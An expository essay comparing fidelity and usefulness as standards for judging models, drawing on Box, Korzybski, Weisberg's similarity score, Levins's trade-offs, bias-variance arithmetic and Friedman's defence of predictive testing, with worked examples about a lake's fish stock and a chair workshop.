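# Fidelity versus usefulness as criteria for judging scientific and economic models

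## Two standards for judging a model

Fidelity and usefulness are two standards by which scientists and economists judge models. A model is a simplified representation of its subject, and can be a set of equations, a computer program, a diagram or a physical object. People use models when the subject is too large, too slow or too complicated to reason about directly. Fidelity is how accurately and completely a model represents its subject. Usefulness is how well it helps someone do a particular job, such as forecasting next year's inflation or deciding how high to build a flood wall. A model can be high in one and low in the other, and economists, statisticians and philosophers of science have long disagreed about which makes a model good.

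### Models, targets and assumptions

The target of a model is the part of the world that someone uses the model to learn about. Suppose a family estimates how long a 300-kilometre drive will take by dividing the distance by 100 kilometres an hour, which gives three hours. The division is the model and the drive is its target. An assumption is anything the family takes for granted to reach that answer. The main one is that the car will travel at exactly 100 kilometres an hour the whole way.

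That assumption is false, and the family knows it. A deliberate falsehood is an idealisation, like the physicist's surface without friction. An abstraction leaves something out without saying anything false about it, as the family's sum leaves out the colour of the car. In *Models and Modelling in Economics*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Morgan and Knuuttila (2008) find this distinction in the work of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. On her account, idealising means changing a feature of an object to make it easier to think about, whereas abstracting means removing features, so it makes no sense to ask how far an abstraction departs from the truth. Uskali Mäki, another philosopher of economics, however, treats both falsehoods and omissions as techniques for isolating a few causes from the influence of everything else.

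Whether a gap in a model counts as an omission or a falsehood depends partly on what the reader takes the answer to mean. The family's sum, for example, also leaves out stops for petrol. If they read "three hours" as time at the wheel, the omission is harmless. If they read it as the time until they arrive, the sum implies that there will be no stops. The same ambiguity arises in equations, because leaving out a term that others add to the total gives the same result as setting it to zero.

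Economists work with assumptions much further from the facts than a constant speed. Morgan and Knuuttila mention perfect knowledge, full employment, perfectly divisible goods and zero transaction costs (deals that cost nothing to make). They say economists commonly regard these as part of a theory's conceptual content rather than as distortions. This helps to explain why complaints about realism so often fail to persuade economists.

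### A faithful picture or a tool

The case for fidelity concerns situations in which a model has not yet been tried. A model that correctly represents how its target works can answer questions its builder never considered, and it has some chance of remaining accurate when circumstances change. A model that gives right answers while misrepresenting how its target works may stop doing so without warning. Careful defenders of fidelity don't ask for every detail. Morgan and Knuuttila quote Mäki's view that a theory isolating a few causes is true if it "correctly represents the isolated essence of the object". In 1957, the economist Tjalling Koopmans described economic theory as a sequence of models that treat aspects of reality separately at first and then "in combinations of increasing realism". On this view, later models will correct the falsehoods in earlier ones. Morgan and Knuuttila doubt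 that economic models have developed this way, since their more radical changes are hard to describe as steps towards realism.

The usefulness standard judges a model by how well it helps someone do a particular job. Every model gets something wrong or leaves something out, and each added detail requires more data and time and makes the model harder to understand. Users who know where a model is wrong can correct for it, as the family does when it adds half an hour for lunch. A model that suits one job may suit another badly, so we can't say whether a model is good until we know what it is for. Philosophers call a model's suitability for a given job "adequacy for purpose". The case for usefulness depends heavily on users knowing the model's limits, because without that condition it would also defend a model that misleads nearly everyone who uses it.

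These two standards are easy to confuse with realism and instrumentalism, which are views about what science is for. Realists hold that science aims at truth, so a good model must get something right about how its target works. Instrumentalists hold that models are tools, to be judged by what they do. Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on method, in which he told economists to test theories by their predictions, is the text economists most often read as instrumentalist. Neither view determines which model to use for a particular task. A realist will still treat the earth as flat when laying out a garden, and an instrumentalist may insist on a very detailed model because its forecasts are better. Mäki, a realist, defends unrealistic assumptions by arguing that a false assumption can help isolate a true cause. For example, a physicist assumes there is no air in order to state correctly what gravity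 does.

### The map comparison

Writers who defend simple models often compare them to maps. The best-known comic version of the comparison is in Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893). A foreign visitor, Mein Herr, explains that his countrymen made maps at six yards to the mile, then a hundred yards to the mile, and finally a mile to the mile. They have never unrolled the last one because the farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight. They use the country itself instead, and he assures his listeners that "it does nearly as well". Muehrcke, in *Maps in Literature*, concludes that mapping consists of selection and emphasis, and that a complete map would be "too true to be useful".

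A few years later the American philosopher Josiah Royce used the perfect map to illustrate infinity, not to criticize mapmakers. He imagined an exact map of England on a level patch of English ground. Since the map lies within England, it must include a picture of itself, which must include a further picture, and so on without end. But his example reached Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had settled in the United States and who wrote the most famous statement of the comparison, that a map is not the territory.

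People who quote Korzybski's statement that a map is not the territory usually leave out what followed it. In *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), the map historian who writes the blog Mapping as Process went back to Korzybski's lecture of December 1931 and his 1933 book, *Science and Sanity*. Korzybski's example was three cities, Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, listed from west to east. A map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw will lead a traveller astray, and in a war or a medical emergency it could do serious harm. Korzybski wrote that people can use a correct map because it shares the territory's structure, by which he meant relations such as which city lies between which. He therefore explained usefulness by a limited kind of fidelity, rather than setting the two against each other. According to Mapping as Process, the English professor S. I. Hayakawa dropped the premise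 about similar structure when he restated the idea for a wide readership in 1939, and later writers have quoted Hayakawa's version under Korzybski's name.

Jorge Luis Borges turned the joke into a one-paragraph fable, *Of Exactitude in Science*. In the empire it describes, the map of one province covers a city and the map of the empire covers a province. The cartographers find even these maps inadequate and draw one that coincides with the empire point for point. The next generations care less for cartography, judge the map cumbersome and abandon it to the weather. Animals and beggars shelter in its tattered remains.

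The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson applied the comparison to economic theory in 1962, writing that a model that took in all the variety of reality would be as useless as a one-to-one map. Economists still quote the remark to justify simplifying. Robinson herself severely criticized mainstream models and wanted theories that fitted the historical situation under study. She saw no conflict between simplifying a model and fitting it to the situation, and there is none. The map comparison shows that complete fidelity is useless, but nobody in the dispute was asking for complete fidelity, and the comparison does not settle how much a model should simplify.

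In *Economists Vs. Economics* (2015), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik answered colleagues who wanted the profession to agree on which model is right. He retold Borges's story and added that people use different maps to drive to work, to travel to another city, and to get around by bicycle, on foot or by public transport. In his view, economics advances by adding to a library of models. Models of imperfect competition did not make the older models of perfect competition obsolete, but they made economists more aware that different circumstances call for different models. A growth model that suits rich countries may be a poor guide in developing ones. The difficulty then lies in choosing a model rather than building one, and Rodrik concedes that the choice is "considerably more difficult than choosing the right map". He calls it a craft and faults the training of economists for neglecting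 it.

### What the London Underground map gets right

Harry Beck's 1931 diagram of the London Underground shows more exactly what a good simplification keeps. Beck drew the railway lines as verticals, horizontals and diagonals, enlarged the crowded centre and pulled in the suburbs. The diagram correctly shows the order of stations along each line and where passengers can change lines, but it distorts distance and direction. Leicester Square and Covent Garden, neighbours on the Piccadilly line, are about 300 metres apart. Chesham, at the far north-western end of the network, is more than six kilometres from the next station, over twenty times as far, but the gap on the diagram is nowhere near twenty times as wide.

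These distortions do no harm to a passenger who wants to know which train to take and where to change, and the even spacing makes the diagram easier to read. But a visitor who uses it to decide whether to walk will take a train from Leicester Square to a place she could have reached on foot in a few minutes. A Londoner with the same diagram walks, because he knows that it distorts distances. Even someone who stays underground can go wrong by choosing the route that looks shorter on the diagram.

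The diagram also passes Korzybski's test. Hardly anyone would notice if the printers drew a north-west line as due north, but if they swapped two stations, passengers would get off at the wrong place, and simplicity would not excuse the mistake. The diagram is useful because it is strictly faithful to the relations its readers depend on, and it can distort the rest. Defenders of simple models who cite the Underground map are therefore relying on a selective standard of fidelity, and they should explain which relations their own models preserve.

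### Where the comparison fails

Anyone can check a map against the ground. If the London Underground diagram put Covent Garden on the wrong line, passengers would discover the error on the first morning. Many of the models that cause the most argument cannot be checked this way. A model of the economy in thirty years' time describes something that does not exist yet. A model of an untried tax describes something that may never exist, and even if a government adopts the tax, nobody will observe the same country in the same years without it. People learn a map's limits by using it, but they may have only the modeller's word for the limits of a model of an untried policy. This makes it much harder to meet the ideal of a user who knows what the model leaves out.

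Unlike a map, an economic model can change what it describes. Morgan and Knuuttila point out that what people know of economics affects how they behave, and what economists know affects policy. For example, a published forecast of a bank failure can help cause the failure.

Errors also spread differently in a model than in a diagram. Beck's false distances don't affect his station order, so a reader can ignore the distances and still rely on the order. The user of a model derives results from all the assumptions together, so one false assumption can alter every result. Morgan and Knuuttila cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman's study of Paul Samuelson's overlapping-generations model, in which people of different ages live and trade side by side. The model is manageable because its people have the same underlying tastes and ability and differ only through ageing. Hausman examined the assumptions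 and found that some were critical to the model's results.

Mapping as Process objects that comparing models to maps relies on a popular notion of maps as pictures that could in principle be perfect, which scholars of mapping do not share. On this view, the joke about the mile-to-the-mile map preserves the ideal it mocks, because it presents the useless map as the perfectly accurate one. The criticism has some force, since a geological map and a street plan of the same town record different things and can't be ranked by how close they come to a complete map. Similarly, calling one model "more faithful" than another may mean nothing until someone specifies in what respect.

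### Box's remark and what it leaves open

The statistician George Box's sentence "All models are wrong, but some are useful" is the other standard citation in defence of simple models. According to the SAS blog post *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), many people credit it to a 1976 article in which Box described science as a repeated confrontation of theory with practice. The complete phrase appears as a heading in a paper he wrote in 1978. The most quoted wording, beginning "Essentially", comes from his 1987 textbook with Norman Draper. The quotation site WIST locates it on page 424 and notes a different version on page 74.

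Under that heading in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) discussed the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and Box added that its form is informative because it grew out of a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. He wrote that there is no need to ask whether such a model is true, if truth means the whole truth, only whether it is "illuminating and useful". People who quote the slogan tend to leave out "illuminating", and with it Box's point that the gas law is valuable partly because it is based on a roughly correct idea of what gases are.

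Box offered the remark as part of an argument, not as an excuse. He opposed trying to provide for every possible defect in advance, which he called an endless road, and proposed a cycle instead. The investigator adopts a simple model, analyses the data as if she believed it, then turns from sponsor to critic and searches the residuals (the differences between the data and the model's values) for patterns the model does not account for. She uses what she finds to develop a new model, and the cycle begins again.

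The slogan by itself gives no help in deciding which errors matter. If all models are wrong, pointing out that a particular model is wrong says nothing against it, and pointing out that some models are useful says nothing in its favour. The rest of Box's paper takes up the problem, for statistical procedures at least. He separated the size of an error from its effect. Let β₀ be the value that some quantity has under the model's assumptions and β its value in reality. The error in the result is then roughly

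(β − β₀) × γ,

where γ is the rate at which the result changes as β changes. A large departure from the assumptions does little damage if γ is small, and a slight departure can ruin the result if γ is large.

His example is the common assumption that measurements follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Statisticians make it when they compare the averages of several groups with the analysis of variance, and when they compare the groups' spread with Bartlett's test. An excess or shortage of extreme values, relative to the normal distribution, has fairly little effect on comparisons of averages. But it affects Bartlett's test so strongly that a departure too small for the usual checks to detect can invalidate the result.

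That case worried Box more than any visible misfit, because the cycle of criticism cannot repair an error that the residuals do not reveal. He mentioned a published analysis of data collected over time in which the researchers had neither allowed for links between successive errors nor checked for them. Their t values, which measure how strongly the data support an estimated effect, were about ten times too large. Box advised building in protection from the start against errors that are likely, harmful and hard to detect, and he complained that statisticians had not always worried about the right things. An investigator can derive γ mathematically, but has to learn how far reality tends to depart from the assumptions from a large enough sample or from experience with similar cases. Someone modelling a policy that no one has tried may have neither.

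## How closeness to reality is measured and what added detail costs

Box's rule gives the effect of one false assumption on one result. To compare whole models by fidelity, we need to know what a faithful model has in common with its target. Philosophers of science have given two main answers: the model has the same structure as its target, or it resembles the target in certain respects.

### The same structure

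In the strictest version of the structural view, a faithful model is isomorphic to its target. Two systems are isomorphic if we can pair off their parts, one to one with none left over, so that a relation holds between parts of one system exactly when the matching relation holds between their partners in the other. Beck's Underground diagram meets this standard for the relation "is the next station to", because two dots are neighbours on a line exactly when the stations they represent are.

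Structure in this sense doesn't depend on what the parts are made of, so a set of equations can represent a swinging weight, but structure alone can't determine what a model represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of a pendulum, which has the same mathematical structure as an electric circuit with a condenser and a coil.

The main problem with isomorphism as a measure of fidelity is that it is all or nothing. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, objects that it gives us no way to call a model's fit fairly good, or to describe a gradual improvement. A frictionless model pendulum swings for ever but a real one stops, so the two are not isomorphic, and by this standard the model is no better than a hopeless one. Some philosophers have therefore proposed looser mappings that allow for gaps. According to the Stanford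 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these help when a model omits one of the target's relations (abstraction), but it is unclear how they handle distortions (idealisation).

### Similarity in stated respects

The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed that a good model is similar to its target in certain respects and to certain degrees. He needed the qualification because any two things are alike in some way. Nelson Goodman, a critic of the idea of similarity, gave the example of a green square, a red square and a red circle. The squares match in shape and the red figures match in colour, so no pair is the most alike until someone decides whether shape or colour counts.

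On Giere's account, the scientist makes that decision and states it. She might claim, for example, that a simple formula gives the time of a pendulum's swing to within one per cent, provided the weight swings no more than 20 degrees to either side. Anyone with a stopwatch can check this claim, which is true even though the formula leaves out air resistance. But Giere gave no general method for combining many such comparisons into a judgement that one model is closer to its target than another.

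### Weisberg's formula

Weisberg tried to supply one by adapting a theory from psychology. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) treated judging similarity as matching features. Features that two things share make them more alike, and features that only one has make them less alike. He allowed the features unique to each thing to be weighted differently, because his subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

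In Weisberg's version, the modeller first lists the relevant features of the model and the target. She divides them into attributes, which are the states and patterns a system shows, and mechanisms, which are the processes that produce them. The weighted form of the score, which Jacquart (2016) reproduces in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, is

S(m, t) = shared ÷ (shared + extraneous + missed),

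where

shared = θ f(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρ f(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ)

extraneous = α f(Mₐ − Tₐ) + β f(Mₘ − Tₘ)

missed = γ f(Tₐ − Mₐ) + δ f(Tₘ − Mₘ).

Here m is the model and t is the target. Mₐ and Mₘ are the model's attributes and mechanisms, and Tₐ and Tₘ are the target's. The sign ∩ marks the features that both have, and the minus sign marks those that the first has and the second lacks. The function f measures the importance of a set of features, in the simplest case by counting them. The six Greek letters (unrelated to Box's β and γ) are weights for each kind of match or mismatch. The score runs from 0, when nothing matches, to 1, when everything does.

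Suppose two ecologists are studying the fish in a lake. They list four attributes of the stock: it rises and falls, its peaks come four years apart, it averages 10,000 fish, and it drops sharply after a hard winter. They also list three mechanisms: pike eat the young fish, crowded fish lay fewer eggs, and ice reduces the oxygen in the water.

They have two models. The wave model, a curve fitted to past counts, reproduces the first three attributes but misses the winter drop. It contains none of the real mechanisms and instead has a built-in four-year clock that doesn't exist in the lake. The food-web model includes the pike and the crowding but not the ice. It gets the rise and fall and the average right, but it misses the winter drop and puts the peaks seven years apart. The seven-year spacing counts as two errors because the model misses a feature the lake has and adds one it lacks.

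| Term | Weight | Wave model | Food-web model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attributes | θ | 3 | 2 |
| Shared mechanisms | ρ | 0 | 2 |
| Extraneous attributes | α | 0 | 1 |
| Extraneous mechanisms | β | 1 | 0 |
| Missed attributes | γ | 1 | 2 |
| Missed mechanisms | δ | 3 | 1 |

One ecologist has to forecast next year's stock, so she gives attributes a weight of 4 and mechanisms a weight of 1. The wave model scores 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60, and the food-web model scores 10 ÷ 23, or about 0.43. Her colleague, who wants to know why the stock fluctuates, reverses the weights. Now the wave model scores 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15, and the food-web model scores 10 ÷ 17, or about 0.59. The ecologists disagree about which model is closer to the lake, even though they agree on every fact about the lake and both models.

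Weisberg intends this result. He suggests that scientists who know the same facts may judge a model's similarity differently, and he ties the weights to the scientists' goals. If the aim is a fully accurate model, every mismatch counts. If the aim is only to show how something could happen, the modeller wants the attributes to match and accepts any plausible mechanism that produces them.

### What the score leaves to judgement

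A fidelity score therefore depends on a choice about what matters. In the lake example, fidelity and usefulness both depend on what somebody wants, although people sometimes present fidelity as the objective standard. The score also depends on how the ecologists count features, not just how they weight them. If they counted pike, perch and herons as three separate mechanisms instead of listing only the pike, a food-web model that included all three would gain two more shared features, although nothing in the lake had changed.

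They also have to decide what counts as sharing a feature. Suppose the food-web model's average is 10,400 fish rather than 10,000. The model shares that attribute if the tolerance is five per cent but not if it is three per cent, and losing the attribute lowers its score on the forecaster's weights from 0.43 to 0.22. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, raises this problem against Weisberg. If a shared feature must be identical in model and target, almost no idealised model shares anything that matters, and successful models get absurdly low scores. If the feature need only be close enough, someone has to decide how close. Khosrowi proposes different tests for different kinds of feature, including identity, numerical closeness and sameness of structure.

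Jacquart doubts that anyone should calculate the score. She notes that Weisberg never works out a figure for a real model, and she worries that scientists would rely on the number and forget the decisions behind it. She would keep the formula as a way of recording what a modeller chose to include and why. She seems right about the formula's value, because in the lake example the table is more informative than any of the four scores.

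A realist can accept all of this and reply that the shared features are still facts. The food-web model and the lake both contain pike, and the wave model doesn't, whatever weights are chosen. The weights determine which facts the ecologists ask about, but not the answers. Some rankings also hold under any choice of weights. If adding ice to the food-web model reproduced the winter drop without creating new errors, the new version would score at least as high as the old one under every set of weights. The ranking depends on the weights only when each model is better than the other in some respect.

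The choice of weights can also be mistaken. Weisberg regards it as partly an empirical matter of fitting means to ends, and he expects well-developed theory to guide it where such theory exists. In biology and the social sciences it often doesn't, and he allows that reasonable people will then disagree. Parker (2020) goes slightly further in *Model Evaluation* and proposes judging a model directly by whether it achieves its user's goal.

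### Levins on generality, realism and precision

The food-web example showed that adding ice improved the model, but it ignored the work of measuring and calculating. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) considered what would happen if biologists tried to build a one-to-one model of several species that evolve, age and compete in a changing environment. He guessed that it would need about 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers would be unable to solve the equations. If someone did solve them, the answer would be a complicated expression of sums, products and quotients that meant nothing to the people who had asked for it.

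Computers have improved enormously since 1966, so the second obstacle is much smaller. The other two have diminished less, because a faster computer can't measure how many eggs a crowded fish lays or make a model's results easier to understand.

Levins concluded that biologists would like models that are as general, realistic and precise as possible, but can't have all three. He described three strategies:

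- Fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured what mattered to one species over a short period and got precise, testable predictions for that case.
- Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. They used general equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags and the condition of the animals, in the hope that the errors would be small or would cancel out.
- Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They often worked with graphs, and assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so their predictions took the form "more here than there".

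Levins thought that how much detail a model should include depends on the question as well as on nature. The founders of population genetics knew that environments change, but they assumed a constant one because they were asking whether weak natural selection could produce evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect falls between those of the two constant values, so including the variation would have complicated their models without helping to answer the question. By the 1960s biologists were asking about varied environments, and the same assumption had become a serious fault.

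### Is the trade-off real?

Levins did not define his three terms exactly, but the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober did in a 1993 critique, to which Plutynski (2006) and others have replied. Roughly, they call a model more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it takes account of more of the causes at work, and more precise if it gives more exact predictions. They argued that on these definitions the three don't always compete, so the trade-off is not logically necessary. For example, a modeller might add a term for pike to an equation in which crowding alone controls the stock. The new equation is more general, because it covers lakes with pike and, with the pike term set to zero, every lake the old one covered. It is also more realistic, because it includes one more cause, and no less precise, because it still gives exact numbers.

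Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, answered that this misses Levins's point, which was about what limited people can do with complicated systems. The equation with the pike term is easy to write down, but using it on a particular lake requires finding out how many pike there are and how much they eat. This reply supports a weaker claim than the one many readers took from Levins, because the trade-off then depends on budgets, instruments and human attention, all of which can change.

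Some of the conflict, however, is a matter of logic. In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, Matthewson and Weisberg (2009) distinguished three kinds of trade-off between two qualities of a model. In the strictest kind, raising one quality always lowers the other. In a milder kind, the two can't rise together. In the mildest, which they named after Levins, the two can't both be at their maximum. They then examined precision and generality. Suppose a model covers fish stocks that grow by 2 to 8 per cent a year, and a biologist narrows the range to 4 to 5 per cent. The model is now more precise, but it covers fewer possible stocks, since it no longer applies to one that grows by 3 per cent. It may still cover every actual stock, if they all happen to grow by 4 to 5 per cent, but narrowing the range can't bring in new ones.

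This result is secure but narrower than Levins claimed, because it doesn't cover realism, which is what the dispute over fidelity is about. A later paper, *The “Structure” of the “Strategy”*, adds that a conflict between generality and precision can't support one of Levins's two arguments for using many models of the same thing. Rice (2025) complains in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* that this literature concentrates on how models represent things and neglects the practical trade-offs that modellers face. So there is no general proof that making a model more realistic must make it worse in some other way. But added realism does have drawbacks, and statisticians can calculate one of them.

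### When a truer model predicts worse

Suppose the lake's fish stock y depends on the food supply x₁ and on the number of ice-free days x₂:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose food supply and ice-free days vary independently, and the ecologists measure each on a scale with an average of zero and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. The noise, meaning everything else that moves the stock, also has a variance of 1. The true value of b₂ is 0.2, so ice-free days have a real but small effect.

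The ecologists don't know b₁ or b₂ and have to estimate them from past years. They can use a full model with both causes or a short model with food alone. The full model is truer. To find out which will predict better, they can split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = noise + squared bias + variance.

Noise is the part that neither model can predict. Bias is how far a model's average prediction would be from the truth if the ecologists could fit it repeatedly to fresh sets of data. Variance is how much the model's predictions would vary from one set of data to the next.

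Leaving out ice-free days biases the short model, which is wrong by 0.2 times x₂ in any given year. The average square of this error is 0.2² × 1, or 0.04. Including ice-free days removes the bias, but the ecologists must then estimate b₂, which adds about 1/n to the variance, where n is the number of years of data. This adds about 0.05 with 20 years of data and about 0.01 with 100. Estimating b₁ also adds about 1/n in both models.

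| | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, short model | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
| 20 years, full model | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 100 years, short model | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 100 years, full model | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

The false model predicts better with 20 years of data, the true model predicts better with 100, and they predict equally well at about 25. The false model does better at 20 years because that is too little data to estimate such a small effect accurately. The estimate of b₂ is typically off by about 0.22, which is more than b₂ itself, and nearly one time in five it would have the wrong sign, making ice-free days appear bad for fish in the full model.

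A difference of 0.01 is negligible, but such differences add up. If there were ten weak causes like ice-free days, each with a coefficient of 0.2, and all the causes were normally distributed, then with 20 years of data the short model's expected error would be about 1.5 and the full model's about 2.4. Important causes still belong in the model. If b₂ were 1 instead of 0.2, omitting it would add 1 to the expected error, while estimating it would still add only 0.05.

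In practice, researchers don't know b₂ in advance, so they can't look up the better model in a table like this one. They usually fit both models to part of the data and see which predicts the rest better, but this is hard with as few data points as many forecasts of AI progress have.

### Explaining and predicting

The short model is less useful for estimating how much food matters, especially if the two causes are correlated. Suppose warm years bring both more food and more ice-free days, with a correlation of 0.9. In the short model, b₁ then includes most of the effect of ice-free days and is too high by 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. Yet omitting ice-free days adds less than 0.01 to the prediction error, because food stands in for the missing cause. The ecologists would need about 130 years of data before the full model predicted better.

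*To Explain or to Predict?*, a 2010 paper by the statistician Galit Shmueli, focuses on this difference. Someone who wants to explain tries above all to keep bias low, so that the model represents the causes correctly. Someone who wants to predict tries to minimize the sum of squared bias and variance, and will accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more. According to Shmueli, a model that represents the causes less accurately tends to predict better when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the causes are closely correlated, or the sample is small. She complained that researchers in many fields fit a model to test a causal theory and then assume that it must also predict well.

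Leo Breiman, another statistician, had described a similar division in 2001 between two cultures. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. Members of the data-modelling culture, which he thought included 98 per cent of statisticians, assume a particular kind of process inside the box, estimate its coefficients, and check how well it fits the data. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts the outputs accurately, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. Breiman sided with the second group. He objected that the first group's conclusions describe the model's mechanism, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly.

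But Breiman also described a limit on what accurate predictions can tell us about how an outcome is produced. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and several models with different predictors may perform almost equally well. Each implies a different explanation of the outcome, and their predictions alone give an analyst little reason to believe one over another.

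## Judging a model by its predictions alone

Nearly half a century before Breiman sided with the algorithmic culture, Milton Friedman told economists to judge a theory by its predictions rather than by whether its assumptions were realistic. He was writing about a dispute over whether business people behave as economics textbooks describe.

### The quarrel over how firms decide

The theory at issue was marginal analysis. A firm's marginal cost is what it spends to make one more unit, and its marginal revenue is what it gains by selling that unit. A firm that wants the largest possible profit expands until the two are equal. Economists used this rule to predict how firms would respond to a new tax, a higher wage or a fall in demand.

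In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported how businessmen said they set their prices. *Theory of Full-Cost or Average Cost Pricing* (Kishore, 2020) gives the sample as 38 entrepreneurs: 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders. Most took the direct cost of a unit, added a percentage for overheads such as rent, and then added a customary profit margin. Hall and Hitch called this full-cost pricing. Most did not compare marginal cost with marginal revenue, and Nitzan (1992) describes the businessmen as quite indifferent to the notion of maximising profit.

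The answers don't establish that much, because a firm can follow the full-cost rule and still charge the price that earns it the most. Suppose a workshop makes chairs at a direct cost of £40 each, has overheads of £300 a week, and sells 100 − p chairs a week at a price of p pounds. Its weekly profit is

(p − 40) × (100 − p) − 300,

which is highest at a price of £70, when it sells 30 chairs and makes £600. The owner has never heard of marginal cost. At her usual output the overheads come to £10 a chair, so the full cost is £50, and she adds 40 per cent because her father did. She also charges £70. An interviewer would learn that she doesn't calculate the most profitable price, but not whether she charges it.

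Suppose the landlord raises the rent by £300 a week. The cost of making one more chair hasn't changed, so the most profitable price is still £70. But the owner's rule now gives a full cost of £60 and a price of £84, at which she sells 16 chairs and makes £104 a week instead of the £300 she would make at £70. The two accounts of her behaviour, which both predicted the old price, now predict different prices, so an economist can tell them apart by watching what she charges.

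In 1946 Richard Lester, an American labour economist, raised a similar question about jobs. After a minimum wage had raised relative wages in the southern United States around 1940, employment in some of the affected industries grew faster in the South than in the North, although marginal analysis seemed to imply the reverse. Lester sent questionnaires to southern manufacturers asking what determined how many people they employed and what they would do if their wages rose relative to those of northern competitors. More than fifty gave usable answers. Most said that demand for their products mattered far more than wages. They also said they would be more likely to respond to higher wages by improving efficiency, installing labour-saving machinery or trying to increase sales than by cutting production. The answer about machinery fits marginal analysis fairly well, since the theory implies that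 firms will replace workers with machines when wages rise.

Fritz Machlup, an Austrian-born economist, replied the same year. He compared the manager to a driver deciding whether to overtake a lorry, who can judge speeds and distances well enough to do it safely without solving the equations that would fully describe the manoeuvre. Machlup distrusted what people say about their own decisions, and he argued that the costs and revenues that matter are those the manager expects, rather than those in the accounts. That last argument is risky because, if only the manager can know what she expected, a defender of the theory can describe almost anything she does as maximising profit.

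### Friedman's argument

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, thought that both sides should have asked whether prices and employment change as marginal analysis implies, instead of arguing about whether managers consult schedules of marginal cost and revenue. He acknowledged in a footnote that Lester had cited some relevant evidence, on how employment responded to the Papen plan in Germany and to American minimum wages. Of the other contributors he listed, only George Stigler had discussed it. Friedman also warned that Machlup came "perilously close to presenting the theory as a pure tautology".

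Friedman's essay starts from the premise that science aims to make valid predictions about things nobody has yet observed. These can include past events. A hypothesis might imply that something happened in 1906, and a search of the records could then confirm or contradict it. Passing many such tests justifies confidence in a hypothesis but never proves it. Any finite set of facts is consistent with an infinite number of hypotheses, so scientists choose among those that pass partly by simplicity and fruitfulness. Friedman admitted that this choice is to some extent arbitrary.

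Economists can seldom run controlled experiments, so they find tests of a theory's predictions slow and hard to interpret. Friedman thought this tempted them to check whether the theory's assumptions look true instead, because that evidence is easier to get. He called the practice "fundamentally wrong" and used a series of examples to show why.

Friedman considered how densely leaves grow around a tree. He hypothesized that they are positioned as if each leaf deliberately sought the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics, and could move rapidly or instantly to any vacant position. This predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side, but less so if the tree stands on a northern slope or something else shades its south side. This is what we observe. Leaves don't deliberate or know physics, but Friedman considered this irrelevant because the hypothesis concerns only their density.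 He preferred the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it is part of a more general theory that has passed a wider range of tests, not because it is more realistic. A realist would answer that the theory covers more cases because it describes what happens inside trees.

An economist could probably predict an expert billiards player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of angles and calculates each shot instantly. Nobody believes he does, but the economist trusts the predictions because a player who couldn't get much the same results some other way would not be an expert. Friedman argued that firms similarly behave as if they knew their costs and demand and calculated the most profitable course. In his view, a businessman who says he prices at average cost tells us about as much as a billiards player who says he "just figures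 it out" and then rubs a rabbit's foot. Friedman compared questioning businessmen about their decisions to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians how they had lived so long.

In a firm, competition takes the place of the calculation. A firm will prosper and expand if its manager's decisions happen to be close to the most profitable ones, even if she makes them by habit or chance. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources. The surviving firms should therefore look like profit maximisers even if none of their managers tries to maximise profits.

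How well this works depends on how much competition there is. After the rent increase, the chair workshop earns about a third of what it could, but it still makes £104 a week, and the owner can carry on for years unless a rival takes her customers. Selection removes firms that lose money much more reliably than it removes firms that earn less than they could. The firms Hall and Hitch studied often had only a few competitors, so this objection applies directly to them. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, recalls that Koopmans also objected in 1957 that economists who rely on natural selection among firms should develop a theory of how that selection works.

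Friedman gave more weight to the theory's record. He wrote that economists had applied it to countless problems and that its implications had repeatedly gone uncontradicted. He conceded that this evidence was scattered and extremely hard to document, and he treated the theory's continued use as indirect evidence for it. Continued use is weak evidence by his own standard of predictive success, since economists may keep a theory because it is convenient or because their teachers used it.

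### Three claims that the essay runs together

Friedman claimed that assumptions are always incomplete. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to cover the soil, the weather, and the colour of every trader's hair and eyes. He conceded that this was "in part a straw man", because critics wanted more realism, not total realism. His better argument is that we can decide which details matter only by seeing how much each one improves our predictions. Everyone agrees that a theory of business should include costs and leave out eye colour, but we can't learn this just by observing that businessmen have both.

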